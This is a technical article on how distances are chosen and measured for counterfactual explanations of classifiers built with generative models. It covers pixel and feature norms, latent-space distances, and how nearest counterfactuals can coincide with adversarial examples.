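# Measuring distances between counterfactual examples made by deep generative models

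## What counterfactual explanations are and what they need a distance for

A counterfactual explanation shows how an input to a trained machine-learning model would have to differ for the model to give another answer. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for people subject to automated decisions. In its example, a bank's model turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. She learns one thing about how the decision depends on her data, and she can check it, contest it or act on it. The explanation does not describe the inside of the model, which may contain millions of numbers.

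For an image classifier, the explanation is another image. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a classifier that sorts portraits into "smiling" and "serious". For a photograph of a smiling woman, a counterfactual would be the same photograph with the mouth changed so that the classifier labels it "serious". *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example, in which an edited copy of an MRI scan could help a doctor find out whether the shape, size or texture of a region led to a tumour diagnosis.

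The *explained model* is the trained classifier or regressor (a model that outputs a number rather than a category) whose prediction is being explained. The *query* is the original input, and the *counterfactual* is a changed version of it that gets a different, chosen prediction. Both are points in *input space*, the space of all possible raw inputs, such as pixel values or entries in the columns of a table.

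Many inputs would flip any given prediction. For example, a photograph of a different person with a serious face would flip a prediction of "smiling", but it wouldn't explain the prediction, because everything else in the picture would have changed too. A counterfactual therefore has to be close to its query, and we need a distance to define "close".

### The objective of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell

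Wachter and colleagues turned the search for a counterfactual into a minimisation:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the query, $x'$ the candidate counterfactual, $f$ the explained model and $y'$ the chosen prediction. The squared term is the prediction loss, which is zero when $f(x')$ equals $y'$ and grows with the difference between them. The second term, $d$, is the distance from the query to the candidate. The weight $\lambda$ sets the relative importance of the two terms.

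The maximum over $\lambda$ looks odd but does something simple. If a candidate misses the target at all, a larger $\lambda$ can make its total as large as one likes, so only candidates that hit the target survive, and among those the smallest distance wins. In practice one solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$, solves again, and stops when the prediction is near enough. Suppose a toy model scores an applicant by dividing her income by £45,000 and approves at a score of 1, and suppose the distance is one unit per £10,000 of income. For the applicant on £30,000, any $\lambda$ below 6.75 leaves her where she is, since moving costs more than it gains. At $\lambda=10$ the minimum sits at about £34,900, at 100 it sits at about £44,000, and at 1,000 it is within about £100 of the threshold. (Later authors sometimes attach the weight to the distance term instead, which only changes the bookkeeping.)

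The objective doesn't specify $d$, and the choice can change the counterfactual a good deal. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, then looked for changes that would bring a student's predicted grade to the average. One student had a grade-point average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. With the squared straight-line distance on the raw numbers, the counterfactual had an exam score of 45.9 and an impossible grade-point average of −1.6. With a sum of absolute differences, each divided by the typical spread of its column, the grade-point average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4. Grade-point averages span far fewer units than exam scores, so even a change that is large for a grade-point average adds little to a distance on the raw numbers.

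Those experiments used tables with a few columns. In images, the smallest pixel change that flips a classifier's prediction is usually an adversarial example, a change that means nothing to people. Wachter and colleagues suspected that such pictures lie slightly outside the space of real images. They argued that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a possible world as to be near the query. They called for further research into natural images and other highly structured data "before counterfactuals can be reliably used as explanations in these spaces".

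### Deep generative models and latent codes

Much of the research that followed relies on deep generative models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) defines these as neural networks that learn the probability distribution of a dataset and can then produce new examples that resemble it. The most important part here is the *generator*, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a *latent code*, into an input such as an image. The space of all latent codes is the *latent space*. A few dozen numbers may be enough to describe a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit. This fits the common assumption that real data lie near a curved surface, called the *data manifold*, which has a much lower dimension than the input space.

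A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder turns an input $x$ into a probability distribution over latent codes $z$, and the decoder, which is the generator, turns a code back into an input. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\bigl[\log p(x|z)\bigr] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the codes near a simple prior distribution $p(z)$, usually a bell curve around zero. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. To make a counterfactual, one encodes the query, alters the code and decodes it. Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues warn in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* that the search can move the code to regions where the prior puts little probability and the decoder's output is hard to trust.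 VAE images also tend to be blurry.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network, the discriminator. The generator turns random latent codes into images, the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones, and the generator improves by making the discriminator err. The images can be very sharp, but training is unstable, and the generator may produce only a few kinds of image and miss the rest of the data. A plain GAN also lacks an encoder, so anyone who wants to edit a given photograph must first find a code that reproduces it. Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues (2021) avoided this search in *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* by training the generator to take the photograph itself as input.

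A normalizing flow is a generator that one can run backwards exactly. Every input has one latent code and every code one input, which means that the code has as many numbers as the input and compresses nothing. In return the model gives the exact probability density of any input:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space around $x$. The price is that only certain network designs are invertible.

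A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training one mixes a clean image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step $t$ grows, until almost nothing of the image remains. A network learns to predict the noise, and by subtracting its predictions step by step one can turn pure noise into a new image. The usual recipe for counterfactuals adds noise to the query only part of the way, which erases detail and keeps the layout, and then removes it while a classifier's gradient steers the result towards the chosen class. What counts as the latent code is less obvious here. It may be the half-noised image, or, in latent diffusion models, the compressed code of a separate autoencoder, where all the noising and denoising then takes place.

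Diffusion models have overtaken GANs on many benchmarks, especially in covering the data's variety and training reliably, according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026). Some of the newest counterfactual methods, including *LeapFactual* (2025) and *CounterFlow* (2026), use flow matching, a related technique in which a network learns a velocity field that carries simple noise to data.

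Searching over latent codes is attractive because each step can only produce images that the generator is able to make, whereas a gradient step in pixel space can change every pixel independently of its neighbours. Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) tested about the simplest version possible in *Latent-CF*. They encoded the query, then followed the gradient of the explained model's output with respect to the code until the decoded image reached the desired probability. Their loss has no distance term, so the method relies on starting from the query's code to keep the counterfactual close to the query.

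On handwritten fours and nines, plain gradient descent on the pixels changed 96.9% of them, while Latent-CF changed 29.7%. Latent-CF also scored somewhat higher on a measure of how common each pixel's value is in the target class, at 0.133 compared with 0.105 for gradient descent. A pixel search with the spread-weighted distance of Wachter and colleagues scored 0.131. A prototype method, which edits pixels but pulls the search towards the average latent code of nearby target-class images, changed only 15.5% of the pixels, but it took 7.3 seconds per image compared with 1.4 for Latent-CF.

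*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) drops the generator altogether, because using one makes it hard to tell whether a change in the image comes from the explained model's decision boundary, from what the generator has learned about how images look, or from the optimiser. On this view, the most useful image for auditing is a close one that the classifier accepts, even if it is not the most realistic. Bender and colleagues keep the generator but similarly hold that a counterfactual exposing a classifier's reliance on the background is more useful than a better-looking one that hides it.

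### The three jobs of a distance

The distance in the Wachter objective runs from the query to the counterfactual. It guides the search, and afterwards it usually serves as a quality score, called *proximity*. Papers report proximity next to the *flip rate*, the share of attempts in which the counterfactual gets the chosen prediction. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) writes it as

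$$\mathrm{FR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\bigl[f(x'_i)=y'_i\bigr],$$

and *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) also calls it the success ratio. A flip rate means little alone, since a method that returned a random real image from the target class would score close to 100% with an accurate classifier. Proximity has a weakness of its own. If a face already sits on the border between smiling and serious, a faint scatter of unrelated pixels may be the smallest change that tips it over, and Bender and colleagues would rather see the mouth change decisively and everything else stay put.

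Plausibility needs a distance from the counterfactual to real data. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) separates plausibility from proximity by defining a counterfactual with three conditions: its distance to the query is at most some threshold $\delta$, the explained model ranks the target class first, and its probability under the real data distribution is at least some threshold $\epsilon$. The paper's definition of an adversarial example shares the first two conditions and reverses the third. A distance between query and counterfactual therefore cannot distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples if it ignores where real data lie. Proximity and plausibility also conflict, because the nearest counterfactual tends to lie just past the decision boundary, where examples are often untypical of their class, as *LeapFactual* points out.

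The remaining use of a distance is to measure how far one counterfactual is from another. In an example from Bender and colleagues, a portrait may stop counting as "blond" because the hair darkens or because a beard appears, and a user would want to see both. A method that offers several counterfactuals for one query needs a way to check their *diversity*, which is how much they differ. Comparing two methods on the same query also requires measuring how far apart their counterfactuals are.

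One function will not necessarily do all of this. Balasubramanian and colleagues explained a model that predicts whether a borrower will default, and for one real loan application three methods gave these counterfactuals:

| | Query | Gradient descent on the columns | Prototype method | Latent-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of default | 94.6% | 50.0% | 35.4% | 48.5% |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 18.8 | 12.4 | 18.9 | 12.7 |
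| Loan amount ($1,000s) | 22.0 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 12.6 |
| Interest rate (%) | 9.2 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 11.3 |
| Annual income ($1,000s) | 51.0 | 79.5 | 85.6 | 52.3 |
| FICO credit score | 589 | 654 | 651 | 656 |
| Term (months) | 60 | 60 | 36 | 60 |

One possible distance is the number of input columns that differ. It has some merit as a proximity score, because advice that changes few columns is easy to communicate. If we ignore the shift of 0.1 in the debt-to-income ratio, the prototype row is nearest to the query with four changes, and the other two rows have five each.

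The same count can measure plausibility, as the number of columns in which a row differs from the nearest real applicant on file. Incomes and ratios seldom match exactly, so an ordinary new applicant may differ from every record in four or five columns. A copy of a real record with the credit score changed to 2,000, on a scale that ends at 850, differs in only one, so by this measure the impossible applicant is more realistic than the ordinary one. The count does little better at comparing counterfactuals. It puts the gradient-descent row and the Latent-CF row five columns apart out of a possible six, although their ratios, loan amounts and credit scores are nearly the same. They differ mainly in income, which one raises by $28,500 and the other by $1,300.

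The same conflict appears in measured data. Van Looveren and colleagues made counterfactuals for heartbeats from an electrocardiogram, using their GAN and the older prototype method. For one heartbeat, the prototype method's change was less than half as large (0.23 against 0.48, as a sum of absolute differences), but the result did not look like a heartbeat of the target class. Over the whole test set, the prototype method's counterfactuals were closer to the original heartbeats and even slightly closer to the data as a whole. They were clearly further from real heartbeats of their target class, so which method is closer to real data depends on which real data are used for the comparison.

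### What makes a distance a metric

In mathematics a distance function is a *metric* if it is never negative and meets three conditions for all points $x$, $y$ and $z$:

- $d(x,y)=0$ only if $x$ and $y$ are identical, and the distance from a point to itself is zero;
- $d(x,y)=d(y,x)$, which is symmetry;
- $d(x,z)\le d(x,y)+d(y,z)$, the triangle inequality: a detour is never shorter than the direct way.

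Being a metric does not make a distance useful. The column count meets all three conditions but was still unsuitable for two of its uses. Some functions that researchers use to compare inputs are not metrics, and the problem this causes depends on which condition they break. A function that compares only hair colour gives zero for two different portraits with the same hair colour, and a diversity check based on it would discard one of them as a duplicate. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric. From a fair coin to a coin that lands heads 90% of the time it is 0.51, and in the other direction it is 0.37. Anyone who uses an asymmetric function has to say which input comes first.

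The squared straight-line distance used in the law-school experiment breaks the triangle inequality. This is harmless for the search, because squaring does not change which candidate is nearest to the query, but it matters when comparing counterfactuals with each other. Under a metric, two counterfactuals that are each within distance 1 of the query are within distance 2 of each other. But if the query is at 0 on a line and the counterfactuals are at 1 and −1, each has a squared distance of 1 from the query, and the squared distance between them is 4.

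## Distances computed on pixels and input features

The simplest way to measure how far a counterfactual lies from its query is to compare the two entry by entry and combine the differences. Let $\delta = x'-x$ be the change, with one number $\delta_k$ for each column of a table or each pixel of an image. Most of the distances in use belong to one family, the $L_p$ distances:

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Bigl(\sum_k|\delta_k|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

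This is the sum of the absolute changes ($L_1$) when $p=1$ and the straight-line distance ($L_2$) when $p=2$. As $p$ grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and in the limit only that change counts, which gives $L_\infty$. The number of changed entries is usually called $L_0$, although the formula doesn't give it directly.

The choice of $p$ determines how a change spreads over the entries. Suppose a model's score is $3x_1+x_2$ and has to rise by 10. Under $L_1$, the nearest counterfactual raises $x_1$ by 3.33 and leaves $x_2$ unchanged, because a unit of $x_1$ adds three times as much to the score. Under $L_2$, it raises them by 3 and 1, in proportion to their weights. Under $L_\infty$, it raises both by 2.5, because raising the second entry as much as the first does not increase the distance. Under $L_0$, raising $x_1$ by 3.33 and raising $x_2$ by 10 are equally close, because each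 changes one entry.

### Small tables

Wachter and colleagues recommended $L_1$ with each column divided by its median absolute deviation (MAD), the "typical spread" of the law-school experiment:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},\qquad \mathrm{MAD}_k=\operatorname{median}_j\bigl|X_{j,k}-\operatorname{median}_l X_{l,k}\bigr|$$

Here $X_{j,k}$ is person $j$'s entry in column $k$. To find the MAD, one takes the column's median, notes how far each entry is from it, and takes the median of those gaps. For incomes of £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £35,000 and £400,000 the MAD is £5,000. The standard deviation is about £149,000, nearly all of it due to one rich person. A raise of £10,000 is therefore a change of 2 after division by the MAD and of 0.07 after division by the standard deviation, and in the second case a search could add large raises almost for free. (The MAD has its own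 weak spot. If more than half of a column's entries are equal, it is zero and the division fails.)

Using $L_1$ matters as well as the scaling. For the law student with a grade-point average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, Wachter and colleagues also tried the squared $L_2$ distance scaled by each column's standard deviation. This removed the impossible grade-point average, but the counterfactual still changed both columns, to 3.5 and 33.1, whereas the $L_1$ version changed only the exam score. Race was a third column, coded 0 or 1, and with the unscaled distance the search set it to values such as 0.9 and −1.0. They corrected this by running the search separately with race fixed at 0 and at 1, then keeping the nearer result. With this method, the number of runs doubles with each additional yes-or-no column.

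The case for these distances is strongest for small tables. Every column has a name and a unit, so the distance measures changes in things that people can recognise and perhaps alter. Anyone can check it by hand, and it doesn't depend on a second trained model that might have faults. $L_1$ and $L_0$ suit advice, which should list few changes. $L_2$ suits cases where modest changes to several columns are acceptable, and $L_\infty$ suits cases where no single column may change much. One can also give larger weights to columns that are hard to change.

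A counterfactual can change only a few entries in a table and still be a bad one. In *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019) compared their method with one by Ustun, Spangher and Liu, using the solution from that method with the fewest changes. For one client whom a model predicted would default on a debt, that solution changed marital status and raised the most recent payment from 80 to 6,010. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, none of the distances above accounts for which columns usually change together.

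### Images

An image has many more entries, and a single pixel means nothing by itself. For example, a greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Suppose one edit changes every pixel by 0.01, and another changes each pixel in a 16 by 16 patch by 0.5.

| | $L_0$ | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.01 | 65,536 | 655 | 2.56 | 0.01 |
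| 16 by 16 patch by 0.5 | 256 | 128 | 8 | 0.5 |

The $L_2$ distance is $0.01\times\sqrt{65{,}536} = 2.56$ for the edit to the whole image and $0.5\times\sqrt{256} = 8$ for the patch. The edit to the whole image is therefore about a third as large as the patch by $L_2$, but about five times as large by $L_1$. If two methods made these edits, either could be reported as staying closer to the query, depending on the norm.

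All four numbers are the same wherever the patch sits, whether it covers a piece of wall in a portrait or the corner of the mouth. Shuffling the pixels of both images in the same random order would also leave every $L_p$ distance between them unchanged, though neither picture would be recognisable.

If the image consists of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, then shifting it one pixel to the right and repeating the first column to fill the gap leaves it looking the same. But 255 of its 256 columns have switched between black and white, so the $L_2$ distance is 255.5, out of a possible 256 for images of this size. A plain mid-grey image is only 128 away from the original.

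*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) reports a test that shifted 28 by 28 pixel windows slightly across real images. The pictures looked almost the same, but a shift of two pixels was enough to change the nearest neighbour among the training images by $L_2$ distance.

A different $p$ would not help much. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared the distances with people's judgements of small image changes and found that no $p$ from 0 to infinity matched those judgements. According to *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), closeness in $L_p$ is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. The stripes show that it isn't necessary. It isn't sufficient because a few pixels can matter a great deal. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that $L_p$ treats all pixels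 the same, although those that form edges or salient regions are more important.

### Why the nearest counterfactual is often adversarial

A misleading distance does more harm in a search than in a ranking, because a search that minimises the distance tends to end at examples where the distance is most misleading.

Suppose a linear classifier gives an image the score $w\cdot x+b$ and puts it in the target class if the score is above 0. Every pixel has a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and the query's score is −3, which the usual logistic function converts to a 5% probability of the target class. Changing all 65,536 pixels by 0.01, each in the direction of its weight's sign, raises the score by $65{,}536\times0.01\times0.01\approx6.6$ and the probability to 97%. Changing only a 16 by 16 patch by 0.5 per pixel, with the signs again matched to the weights, raises the score by $256\times0.5\times0.01\approx1.3$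 and the probability to 15%. The scattered edit has about a third of the patch's $L_2$ distance but raises the score about five times as much.

Just reaching the decision boundary takes less than 0.005 per pixel, a little more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary grey image. A person would see no difference. In general the smallest $L_2$ change that raises a linear score by $m$ is

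$$\delta=\frac{m}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w,$$

which touches every pixel that has any weight at all. Deep networks aren't linear, but over short distances the gradient of the score plays the part of $w$. The effect comes from the number of entries. In a table of ten columns with the same weights, changes of 0.01 would raise the score by 0.001.

Using the $L_1$ distance doesn't make the search work for images. It concentrates the change on the pixels with the most influence, but a pixel, unlike an income, means little on its own, and a few altered pixels look like specks of dust. One of the attacks that Wachter and colleagues cite changes a single pixel.

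DeepFool, an algorithm for attacking classifiers, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its class. Wachter and colleagues called the result "a counterfactual by a different name". They still distinguished adversarial examples from counterfactuals, partly because they suspected that adversarial images don't come from a "possible world", and partly because they considered the distances used in standard attacks unsuitable. Those distances favour small changes to many variables over a few changes that people can interpret.

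But that leaves everything to the choice of $d$, and their own choice for tables doesn't carry over to pixels. (Browne and Swift later argued that no distance can draw the line.)

### When the two searches coincide

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when a counterfactual search and an attack return the same point. They wrote the Wachter objective with the weight on the distance, as $(f(x')-s)^2+\lambda\|x'-x\|_2^2$, where $f$ is the score and $s$ its target. If the score is linear near the query, with weights $w$, the best change is

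$$\delta_{\text{Wachter}}=\frac{s-f(x)}{\lambda+\|w\|_2^2}\,w,\qquad\text{and DeepFool's is}\qquad \delta_{\text{DeepFool}}=-\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

Both changes point along $w$ and can differ only in length. If the target score is 0, a probability of one half, they become identical as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. (The paper gives a specific $\lambda$ at which they match, but its derivation drops a factor of $1/\lambda$; the match holds in the limit.) An attack by Carlini and Wagner minimises the distance plus $c$ times a penalty for missing the target class. Its change is $c\,w$, so it agrees with the Wachter search in the same limit if $c=(s-f(x))/\|w\|_2^2$.

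For other settings Pawelczyk and colleagues bounded the distance between the two solutions. The bound for DeepFool is

$$\|x_{\text{Wachter}}-x_{\text{DeepFool}}\|_p\le\left\|\Bigl(I-\frac{ww^{T}}{\lambda+\|w\|_2^2}\Bigr)\frac{s-f(x)}{\lambda}+I\,\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\right\|_p\|w\|_p,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. When $s=0$ every term contains $f(x)$, so the bound is tighter for queries near the decision boundary. It can be very loose all the same. For the linear image classifier above, with $\lambda=1$ and $s=0$, DeepFool moves the image by 1.17 and the Wachter search by 1.02. The two results are 0.16 apart, and the bound allows 6.5.

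A second pair of methods, C-CHVAE for counterfactuals and natural adversarial examples for attacks, looks for the latent code nearest to the query's code whose decoded input changes class. Their objectives are the same if they share an encoder and a generator and no columns have to stay fixed. They may still return different points, because each samples codes at growing distances from the query's code until one works. If they succeed at distances $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the distance between any two generator outputs is at most $L$ times the distance between their codes, the two results are at most $L(r_1+r_2)$ apart.

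Pawelczyk and colleagues tested these bounds on three tabular datasets: Adult (48,842 people, predicting income), COMPAS (10,000 defendants, predicting release on bail) and German Credit (1,000 loan applications). They used logistic regression and small neural networks, and measured distance with $L_2$ throughout. No result violated a bound. For the gradient-based searches, this is weak evidence because the bounds can be very loose. Also, the score in logistic regression is exactly linear, so the bounds had to hold there if the searches converged.

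Their rank correlations are more informative. For each person they ranked the columns by how the counterfactual search changed them, did the same for the attack, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These are the averages for COMPAS with a neural network:

| | Wachter search | C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.93 | 0.67 |
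| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Natural adversarial examples | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Across the datasets, correlations were highest, between 0.90 and 1.00, when both methods in a pair used gradients in input space or both searched latent codes. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask how a decision maker could then distinguish an attack from an explanation.

With tabular data, one way to check a counterfactual is to read it. A change in someone's weekly working hours has a plain meaning whichever algorithm proposed it, so the high correlations don't make these counterfactuals meaningless. The correlations do show that nothing in an $L_2$ counterfactual search steers it away from adversarial examples. A person can't read individual pixel changes, so image counterfactuals need a different safeguard against adversarial examples.

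### Searching through a generator

A common reply is to keep the distance and restrict the candidates to what a generative model can produce. Vaeth and colleagues put it formally as

$$\arg\max_{x'\sim p_\theta}\ \lambda\,p_{\text{cl}}(y'\mid x')-d(x,x'),$$

where $p_{\text{cl}}$ is the explained model's probability for the chosen class and $p_\theta$ is the distribution that the generative model has learned. Their requirement that a counterfactual be probable under the data no longer appears as a separate condition, because drawing candidates from $p_\theta$ is supposed to guarantee it.

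This prevents the crudest failures. The classifier above was fooled by 65,536 tiny changes, each with its own sign, and a generator with fifty latent numbers that has learned to draw faces can hardly produce that exact pattern. But generators can also produce natural adversarial examples. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* that high-capacity generators make this problem worse, since they can produce images that lie on the data manifold and still exploit a poor distance. The formula also still contains $d$, so if $d$ is a pixel distance, its faults remain.

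REVISE, the method of Joshi and colleagues, makes this easy to see. Like Latent-CF, it takes gradient steps on the code $z$, starting from the query's own code, but its loss includes a distance:

$$\ell\bigl(f(G(z)),y'\bigr)+\lambda\,c\bigl(x,G(z)\bigr),$$

where $G$ is the generator (usually a VAE decoder), $\ell$ is the prediction loss and $c$ is a distance between the query and the decoded candidate. It stops when the prediction flips. Only the codes move, but $c$ compares inputs, which for images means pixels. If $c$ is the squared $L_2$ distance, its gradient with respect to the code is

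$$\nabla_z\|x-G(z)\|_2^2=-2\,J^{T}\bigl(x-G(z)\bigr).$$

The matrix $J$ contains the rate at which each pixel changes with each latent variable. The generator therefore limits which changes are possible, and the pixel differences determine which of those changes count as small.

Suppose a generator of striped images has one latent number that slides the stripes sideways and another that fades them to grey. Every image it makes is a legitimate member of its dataset. The pixel $L_2$ distance is 255.5 for a one-pixel slide that nobody would notice, but 128 for erasing the stripes altogether. If either change would flip the prediction, REVISE's objective favours the erasure.

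REVISE can still reveal bias in a classifier. Joshi and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell black hair from blond in photographs of celebrities. They deliberately biased one by choosing training photographs in which everyone with black hair was male and everyone with blond hair was female. When they used REVISE to change people's hair colour, a separate gender classifier's prediction changed significantly more often on the images made for the biased model. However, the test used the same distance for both models, so it doesn't show whether that distance selected the right counterfactual for either.

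Their results on credit records raise more doubt about input distance as a score. With a linear classifier, they raised $\lambda$ from 0.00001 to 10, which should pull counterfactuals closer to their queries. The mean input distance stayed between 3,607.4 and 3,607.9, and the median number of changed columns stayed at nine. Meanwhile, the mean distance between the latent codes of query and counterfactual grew about seventyfold, from 0.0067 to 0.477. A likely reason is that bills and payments run into the thousands and outweigh the columns that count months, so changes in the rest of the table hardly affect the score.

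A counterfactual image can have a low pixel distance and still be a bad explanation. Zaher and colleagues ran REVISE with a modern image generator on photographs of animals, human faces and plant leaves. Of the five methods they compared, REVISE had the smallest $L_2$ distance on all three datasets, but they judged every REVISE image in their published comparison to be adversarial. They made that judgement by eye and were promoting their own method, which had the smallest $L_1$ distance on all three datasets.

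## Straight-line distance between latent codes

REVISE searches over latent codes but measures distance in pixels. The obvious next step is to measure the distance between the codes themselves. If $z$ is the query's code and $z'$ the counterfactual's, this is

$$d(z,z')=\|z-z'\|_2.$$

The straight-line distance between latent codes takes little computation, and researchers still use it. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) keeps counterfactuals close to their queries by minimising a distance in latent space. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) uses the straight-line distance from a code to its neighbours in the target class to judge how well real data support a change to that class.

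### The case for latent distance

A latent space usually has far fewer dimensions than the input space, and nearby codes often decode to images that differ in ways people recognise. A slightly rotated digit can be far from the original in pixels even though it has hardly changed. In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022) use this example to argue for measuring distance along the data manifold, which they equate with straight-line distance in latent space.

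Searching over codes also accounts for how features vary together. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran Latent-CF on 1,000 loan customers whom their model expected to default. Gradient descent on the columns changed nearly every customer's data in the same way, cutting the loan amount by 37% and raising income by 58% on average. Latent-CF changed the loan amount by an average of 26% in absolute terms, but the mean signed change was only 4% because it raised the amount for some customers and lowered it for others.

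Latent-CF also tests a VAE in place of a plain autoencoder. The VAE's prior makes its latent space more regular, but its counterfactuals changed almost as many pixels on digits and fitted the data slightly less well on loans. Since the method's loss has no distance term, these results support searching through a decoder but don't show whether the distance between two codes is a good measure of anything.

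Dombrowski and colleagues tested that more directly. They searched the codes of a normalizing flow in the same way as Latent-CF, until the target class's probability reached a threshold such as 99%. To first order, one step of size $\lambda$ moves the image by

$$\Delta x=\lambda\,JJ^{T}\nabla f,$$

where $\nabla f$ is the gradient in input space and $J$ again holds the rate at which each pixel changes with each latent number. An ordinary gradient step would be $\lambda\nabla f$.

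Suppose the data form a thin horizontal strip in the plane and the generator is $G(z_1,z_2)=(z_1,\,0.01z_2)$. If the gradient in input space is $(1,10)$, an ordinary step goes almost straight up and out of the strip. Multiplying the gradient by $JJ^T$ gives $(1,\,0.001)$, which follows the strip. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for a well-trained flow, the part of the step that leaves the data manifold goes to zero as the data get thinner. They also tested this on points along a helix, where the distance to the true manifold is easy to calculate. Across 1,000 successful searches, the median distance from the helix was 2.34 when searching in input space and 0.01 when searching in latent space.

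The strip also shows why latent distance might expose adversarial examples. Moving 0.1 along the strip changes the code by 0.1, but moving 0.1 across it changes the code by 10. The same thing happened with images, where the adversarial examples came from gradient steps on pixels and the counterfactuals from gradient steps on codes:

| Mean distance from the query | Adversarial, in pixels | Counterfactual, in pixels | Adversarial, in latent space | Counterfactual, in latent space |
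|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), four to nine | 2.5 | 4.8 | 41.9 | 35.3 |
| Faces (CelebA), not blond to blond | 2.8 | 19.1 | 473.7 | 138.4 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert), healthy to enlarged heart | 1.6 | 13.7 | 355.5 | 64.9 |

The adversarial examples are closer to the query than the counterfactuals when distance is measured in pixels, but farther from it when distance is measured in latent space. The order was the same in two further tasks, in which a network counted pedestrians in a shopping mall. This is partly expected, because each search stayed close to the query in the space where it took its steps. But separately trained classifiers also accepted the latent-space results more often, which suggests that the changes were real.

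The result depends on using a flow, which has a code for every possible image, including noise. An autoencoder with fifty latent numbers cannot record most pixel noise, so its encoder may give an adversarial image nearly the same code as the query. The latent distance would then be too small to reveal the attack.

### Equal steps with unequal effects

In the strip, a latent step of 1 moves the output by 1 in one direction and by 0.01 in the other. This unevenness is useful when it separates real changes from noise, but it is a problem when it varies along the data manifold, because equal latent distances then correspond to very different changes in the image.

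Training tends to produce such variation. *Latent Space Cartography* (2019) points out that most generative models learn to fill the latent space without holes, although real data often have gaps between categories. The generator therefore has to compress each gap into a thin region of latent space.

Suppose half of the data lie evenly between 0 and 1 and half between 9 and 10, and the model has a single latent number with a standard Gaussian prior. The generator then sends negative codes to the lower group and positive codes to the upper one. The codes −0.05 and 0.05 are only 0.1 apart, but they decode to 0.96 and 9.04. The codes −2 and −0.05 are 1.95 apart and decode to 0.05 and 0.96. Judged by latent distance, the point in the other group is about twenty times nearer than the one in the same group. In the data it is about nine times further away. (A neural network is continuous, so in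 practice it would cross the gap very steeply instead of jumping.)

*Latent Space Oddity* (Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, 2017) shows the same thing for a VAE trained on handwritten zeros and ones. In straight-line distance, two codes on opposite sides of the class boundary are close together, and a third code from deep inside one class is far from both. When the distance accounts for how the decoder stretches the latent space, the two codes from the same class are the closer pair.

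They then measured how much this matters for grouping digits. They used k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into clusters by their distance to cluster centres, to recover three digits at a time from their latent codes. With straight-line distance, the clusters scored 78% against the true labels for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and 65% for 5, 6 and 9. With a distance that follows the generator's output, the scores were 94% and 81%. That distance also lengthens paths through regions where the generator is uncertain, so uneven stretching may not account for the whole gain.

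Other evidence is more favorable to straight lines. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) found surprisingly little curvature in VAEs trained on celebrity faces and on photographs of house numbers. Straight lines in latent space were close to the shortest paths along the generated surface. A straight line can be the shortest path and still have a misleading length, as in the example with one latent number, where there is only one path. But the paper also concludes that distances were roughly preserved. Perhaps faces vary more continuously than digit classes do, though that doesn't explain the house numbers. The paper cautions that it covers one type of model and two datasets, and that the remaining differences could matter in some applications.

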